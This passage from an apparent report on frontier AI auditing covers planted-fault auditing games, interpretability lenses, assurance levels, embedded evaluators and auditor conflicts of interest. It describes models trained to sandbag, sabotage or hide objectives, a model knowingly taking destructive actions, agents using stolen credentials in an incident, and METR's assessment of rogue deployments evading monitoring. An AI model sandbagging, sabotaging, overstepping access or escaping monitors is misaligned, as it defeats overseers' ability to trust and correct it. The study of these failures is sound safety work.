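A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

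That gain is smaller than it looks. If each agent had an independent 13 percent chance and somebody could always pick out the right answer, four agents would be enough to reach 43 percent. The shortfall is probably because the agents shared blind spots or because the correct hypothesis was hard to tell from the wrong ones. Anthropic had also developed the agent on the same game, so the rate may not carry over to other games.

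Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. It also tested two other agents. One wrote behavioural tests for a named fault, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the fault from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

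*AuditBench* extends this from one hidden objective to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. They report that models trained on the documents confessed on about 51 percent of prompts before this second step, and on about 2 percent after the stronger method.

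An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which did not use the target's internals. That tool had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

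White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3 percent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

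Tools that use the internals helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. A list of active autoencoder features, some of them about AI governance, raised that to 8. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools, which don't use the internals, reached 15.

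Often the tools found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. The autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

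These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key. The difference may be partly because the 2025 game let participants search the training data. *AuditBench* also used general-purpose autoencoders that other researchers had built for Llama. Access to internals is more useful with tools made for the model being audited, and a developer is in a much better position to make them than an auditor who arrives a few weeks before release.

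### Sound models and false alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting all of them. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. One team trained two models to sandbag, or hide what they could do, by underperforming on certain tests unless a password was present. The other team received those two models along with three sound ones that had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

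In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, the transcripts, any prompts they chose and probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three sound models. The probes did better than the black-box methods and correctly detected deception in a sandbagger, but they also responded to the double negatives. The auditors had no good way to decide which signals to trust.

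In the second phase the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, no better than if they had labelled every model as sandbagging. But training on a single correct worked answer from the test was enough to restore full performance in all the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability doesn't need to tell them apart, since she can train the model briefly and measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this, but caution that models locked by a password may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform on their own.

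In January 2026, Anthropic's staff ran a blind test of the company's own pre-release audit (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A human auditor, then given two hours to reach a verdict, classified all five versions correctly.

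On its own, the agent exposed one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear evidence, including statements of intent, but the agent lost it when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The audit was behavioural and did not depend on looking at activations, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

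The table sets the detection rates side by side. A dash means that the test included no sound models.

| Test | Auditor | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | – |
| Hidden objective | Anthropic's agent, alone | 13% | – |
| Hidden objective | Anthropic's agents, pooled | 42% | – |
| *AuditBench* | Agent with chat only | 35.5% | – |
| *AuditBench* | Agent with the best black-box tool | 58.0% | – |
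| Sandbagging, first phase | Human team with probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | Human with an agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

### Faults that nobody planted

Developers already use white-box methods on models they are about to release. Anthropic tried activation oracles, autoencoder features and maps of how features influence one another as practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it monitored activations on a large scale across records of the model's training. Such methods can help answer questions that a transcript alone could leave open. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic reports that, judging by its internals, the model is aware that these actions cross a line while it takes them.

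None of these findings comes with a detection rate, because nobody knows every fault in a real model. Researchers plant known faults so that they can measure one, but planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. *AuditBench* acknowledges this limitation. It planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, and other research has found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A tendency that built up over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse.

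Taylor and colleagues point out that the bias can also be in the opposite direction. Their opponents trained the models directly to underperform and to fool the auditors' methods. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reason about it openly in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. But it might also adapt when auditors try to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

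Planting faults in an AI model to test an audit is like hiding twenty misspellings in a manuscript to test a proofreader. The number caught is informative about the proofreader even if nobody knows how many real misspellings there are, provided that the hidden ones are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Nobody can check that condition for AI models yet, so the best available substitute is to plant faults in many different ways. The the choice of method made a large difference in *AuditBench*, where the agent's success rate, averaged over all tools, was 51.3 percent on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Audits also find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent found several in Claude 4 that the company later described in its published assessment, although such finds can't show what the agent missed.

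### A dependable test or one layer among several

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that research on models' internals could produce a dependable test for faults. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected in the same year that such research would provide one fallible layer of protection among several. Both want the research to continue, but they disagree about whether a developer could ever rely on such a test when it finds no faults.

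The best new evidence for Amodei's side came in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the Jacobian lens, an improvement on the logit lens. The logit lens treats an early layer's numbers as if they were already in the form that the last layer uses, which they often aren't. The new method estimates the translation. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations carries through to the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix, J. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for every word is then

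scores = U × J × h

where h is the activation and U is the model's usual conversion from numbers to words. The highest scores belong to words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, even if it doesn't say them this time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please faulty reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which indicated that the model took the situation for a test. When the researchers removed those representations, hidden malicious behaviour could come out. No purely behavioural test can do this, and it matters for judging whether a model like GPT-6 Astra behaves better or is just better at recognising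 tests. The method still risks producing artefacts, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show, because a model with part of its activity removed is not quite the model that customers will use.

The lens's limits support Nanda's view. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and misses most of what the model represents. Seeing "secretly" in a reading is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since a fault could lie in the automatic processing that the lens doesn't cover. A dependable test would require some assurance that the readings leave out nothing important, which no method here provides. For now the evidence fits the layered view better, though methods that barely existed in 2025 are improving quickly enough that this could change.

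The layered view assumes that the layers fail independently. If two independent checks each miss 42 percent of faults, only about 18 percent will get past both. But if the checks share the same blind spots, the second adds nothing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's audit of that model. The AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. Reading activations is valuable in a layered audit mainly because it can fail in different ways from reading transcripts.

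### How sensitive is an audit?

An audit's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a defective system, and none of these tests gives a single figure for it. Catching all three saboteurs in the sabotage test still leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities. An audit that catches a share s of saboteurs will catch three out of three with probability s³. Setting s³ to 0.05 gives s = 0.37, so at 95 percent confidence the sensitivity could be as low as 37 percent. By the same reasoning, clearing both of two sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78 percent.

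*AuditBench* has far more runs, and its rates can serve as rough guesses at sensitivity. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and that the audit never raises a false alarm, which is generous. With a sensitivity of 58 percent, the chance that a model with a clean audit still has the fault is

(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent

So the audit roughly halves the risk. If the agent's success rate is only 22.2 percent, its average on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

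## Who audits frontier systems, and what are they allowed to see?

In the tests with planted faults, researchers had built or trained the models themselves and could give their auditors as much access as they liked. Auditors of a commercial model see only what its developer agrees to show them. Most of this work is done by a few research organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and by government institutes in Britain and the United States. Some get a few days with a nearly finished model and others get months inside the company, so their conclusions don't all deserve the same confidence.

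### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company says about itself to audits whose conclusions should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
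|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
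| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

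The levels also differ in the conclusions an auditor could sign. After an AAL-1 audit, she might write that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, she might write that she repeated the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. After an AAL-3 audit, she could state that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, because its records account for its computing power. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may one day be necessary to verify safety agreements between the United States and China, when neither side would trust the other's claims.

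They loosely estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

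The higher levels take more work partly because they cover more of the company. An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that built it. The company may run an internal version with wider permissions than the public product, or someone may enable a new tool after the audit. A system may be unsafe even if each of its components is safe alone. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the product's safeguards.

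### Tests shortly before release

Until recently, outside assessors often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. For its model o3, however, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations it worked with. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such work is meant to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

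The two government institutes, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, mostly evaluate systems rather than audit them. AISI switched off the developers' filters for its hacking challenges, and Brundage and colleagues list this kind of access under AAL-1.

OpenAI describes the government institute's early access to o3 as something it granted as part of its consultation with experts, so a government institute may be no better placed than a private one to demand more access. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to become more important at AAL-4, where an auditor would probably need state backing for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

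Even a good test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe harm could come from a model long before its release, while only the developer's staff use it. Much of the risk also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and what its staff do when they see something worrying. A tester who has only the model can't examine either. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to work inside developers. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the argument, because the behaviour arose during development, long before a final test could have caught it.

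### Four companies in one month

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR tried to fill this gap. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that AI companies use internally, whether or not the companies release them to the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

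METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The evidence came from METR's own tests, information from the companies, published research and an exercise at Anthropic in which embedded testers acted as an adversary.

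METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Since opportunity depends on the safeguards, this implies that METR found weaknesses in developers' monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

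METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

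The report also includes a redaction statement, in which METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can't see what a company removed, but they can at least learn from such a statement whether METR thinks the removals matter. METR concedes that this judgment was subjective, and that the text doesn't note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

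A more serious weakness is that any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. A reader therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part, disliked what METR was finding and left. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. But METR couldn't compel companies to take part, and a stricter rule might have left it with fewer than four. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design, and that it withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question.

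The exercise resembles an AAL-1 audit in duration and access to the models, but METR looked at how whole companies use AI, whereas AAL-1 concentrates on a single system. METR had about a month for four companies, so it probably had to take much of what they told it on trust.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident on its premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team consisted of two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

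The team could read records that outside testers rarely see, including the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. But it could investigate only activity from 7 to 13 July, and only seven listed questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The team also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

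The three-person team had far too much material to read in six days, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged that such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to another company's project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reviewer to check, it answered that the first might have overstated the problem. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

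The investigators estimated that analyzing one week's activity took about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices, which OpenAI paid for. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost that much. If incidents continue to produce this many records, the cost of reading them may limit an audit as much as the developer's willingness to share them.

Critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had limited the dates and questions, could redact the report before publication and would decide whether to invite the same people to investigate the next incident. One suggestion was to give a neutral body the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The critics are right that OpenAI held most of the power over scope and publication. Still, OpenAI widened the access when the first set of data proved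 inadequate, and the published report contained a good deal that reflected badly on its agents.

The investigation doesn't fit neatly into the four levels. The visits were shorter than an AAL-1 audit, but the records were more revealing than those an AAL-1 auditor normally gets. On the scale, time and access increase together, but a developer can grant one without the other.

### The promise of employee-like access

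An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, records and staff. She would not have to learn the company's systems from scratch after every incident, and the company could show her sensitive material without sending it outside. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

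*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating disputes. It also recommends that evaluators cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the company's models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. According to Mother Jones, METR proposed in October that outside experimenters should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

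Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that a developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. There is a good case for this delay when publication would help an attacker, but a weaker one when the finding is that the company broke its own rules.

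On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable.

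The value of the auditor clause depends on what the auditor can see. A company would have an external auditor whether it hired someone to test one model for three weeks or gave them authority to examine any decision for several years. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its next step, a set of agreements with embedded assessors, supports the commitment to independent assessment it made in the Accord.

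### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced those agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors examine different subjects and have different access.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data and code, records of flagged behaviour |
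| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, including any that its own tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

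METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Transluce can read raw chains of thought from at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. This access lets them learn much more than an outside tester would from a finished model.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit because it involves checking four stated claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's is the least like an audit. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to debug and improve models. The blogger thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

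None of the four has been promised access close to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR's agreement is narrower than its October proposal, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

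The assessors differ from employees most obviously in whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to speak with employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

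Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can examine only the agreed models, periods and questions, and can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer on the approved list tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week. To publish this, Apollo needs either independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the engineer is not on the list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore can't safely use Apollo to report a problem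 without OpenAI's knowledge.

These rules protect OpenAI against an evaluator who publishes gossip or misunderstands a colleague's remark. They also let outside readers see some of the gaps. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls it essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But a reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm something still doesn't know whether it was true.

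Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside the company, because outsiders can already test released models to some extent but can't reach internal ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it could act on bad news about an internal model even though Transluce can't publish it. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

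The agreements also leave out a central part of auditing. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Brundage and colleagues would expect this of an AAL-2 audit, which can establish whether a company followed its release procedure. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come closer by including how test results inform decisions to release a model. For now, Apollo's pilot is as long as an AAL-2 audit and includes some of the same documents, but no assessor has the authority that AAL-3 requires to examine any area of concern.

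OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

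It is reasonable for a company to start with pilots when there is no agreed standard for embedded evaluation. But Altman promised a level of access, and the lack of a standard does not explain why assessors can't read messages that employees can. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. This objection applies even if OpenAI never abuses that power, because outsiders couldn't confirm that.

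By 28 November, when thezvi's post appeared, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired had also criticised the terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. In the post, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the pilots worthwhile, provided that OpenAI treats them as a first step.

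Transluce's report should provide some evidence on that point, because Transluce has committed to listing what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI approves most requests for internal records, Transluce will have had more access than the written terms suggest. Readers will also be able to see which of the requested records OpenAI declined to share.

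## Who pays the auditors, and can they report bad news?

OpenAI chose the four assessors it announced in November 2026 and will decide whether to invite them back. An auditor in that position has a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest, because her report could hurt the company that decides whether to invite her back.

### What a bad report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds something damaging and could leave it out of her report. Publishing it raises the chance that the company drops her by q, and the company's future business is worth V to her. If she leaves it out, there is a chance c that somebody later exposes the omission, which would cost her P in penalties and lost reputation. She comes out ahead by keeping quiet if

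qV > cP

Say the company pays her $500,000 a year and she expects five more years of work, so V is $2.5 million. If a bad report raises her chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points, it costs her $1 million on average. With a 2 percent chance of exposure, P would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh that. I made these numbers up, but

 opacity does push c down. When an AI auditor reports no hidden fault and one turns up later, nobody can easily tell whether she concealed it or missed it, as a competent auditor might have.

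V can be access instead of money. An evaluator who takes no fee still needs the company to let her test its next model, or she has little to study, publish or show her donors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's decision to leave some unflattering but weakly supported claims out of its report on four companies is consistent with that pressure.

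Other ties can have the same effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists shares in the company, bonuses linked to its performance and the prospect of a job there. It also gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and that ignored signs of fraud.

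### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on this problem took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor each year, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

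*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

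Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors also favoured numbers that would attract little attention. Their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share to roughly 5 percent.

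Some firms audited plants under both the old and the new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

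The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. More truthful reports would probably have reduced air and water pollution less if nobody had been likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

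### From factories to models

In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules, so choosing reputable evaluators may not be enough for AI audits. But AI auditing could reproduce Gujarat's problem more easily than its reforms.

| Gujarat reform | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | A public body assigns evaluators to developers | Few evaluators are qualified |
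| Fixed fee from a central pool | A levy on developers pays for audits | Somebody must set a fee that covers serious work |
| Surprise repeat measurements | A second team repeats part of the audit | A hidden disposition has no meter reading |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Higher pay for finding planted faults | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could sample the same chimney and get a number close to the truth. A second AI audit team can similarly repeat part of an audit, such as rerunning a hacking test on a saved copy of the model or checking the logs behind a company's statement that it followed its release procedure. But if two teams look for a hidden tendency to sabotage work and neither finds one, both may have missed it. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward auditors for missing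 the same things it missed.

Planting faults could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A regulator could likewise slip altered models into an auditor's workload, as researchers do in auditing games. An auditor who hid a fault to please a developer would then risk hiding a planted one, which raises c in the inequality above. This works only if nobody tells the auditor which faults are planted. The developer would probably have to help make the altered models, and it has a reason to tell her.

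### Unpaid evaluators and paid ones

METR deals with the conflict of interest by refusing fees. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to CNBC (2026), though OpenAI covered the computing. METR can afford this because donors support it. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

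An auditor that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access. METR also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account, but they can't see what an evaluator decided to leave out of the first draft.

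Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves the older, financial kind of conflict of interest. Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, citing urgency, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. The objection is to these incentives, not to Accenture's conduct. A large firm may also find it easier than a small nonprofit to survive the loss of one client, but Arthur Andersen was large and still failed to audit Enron strictly.

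More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September 2026 asking for stronger protections. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signers want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. According to Tom's Guide, they oppose embedded evaluators having other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, which would seem to rule out Accenture as an evaluator at Anthropic.

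Admitting several groups of auditors would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding, since another group might publish it. But if the company can still choose which groups return, it can gradually drop the more critical ones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

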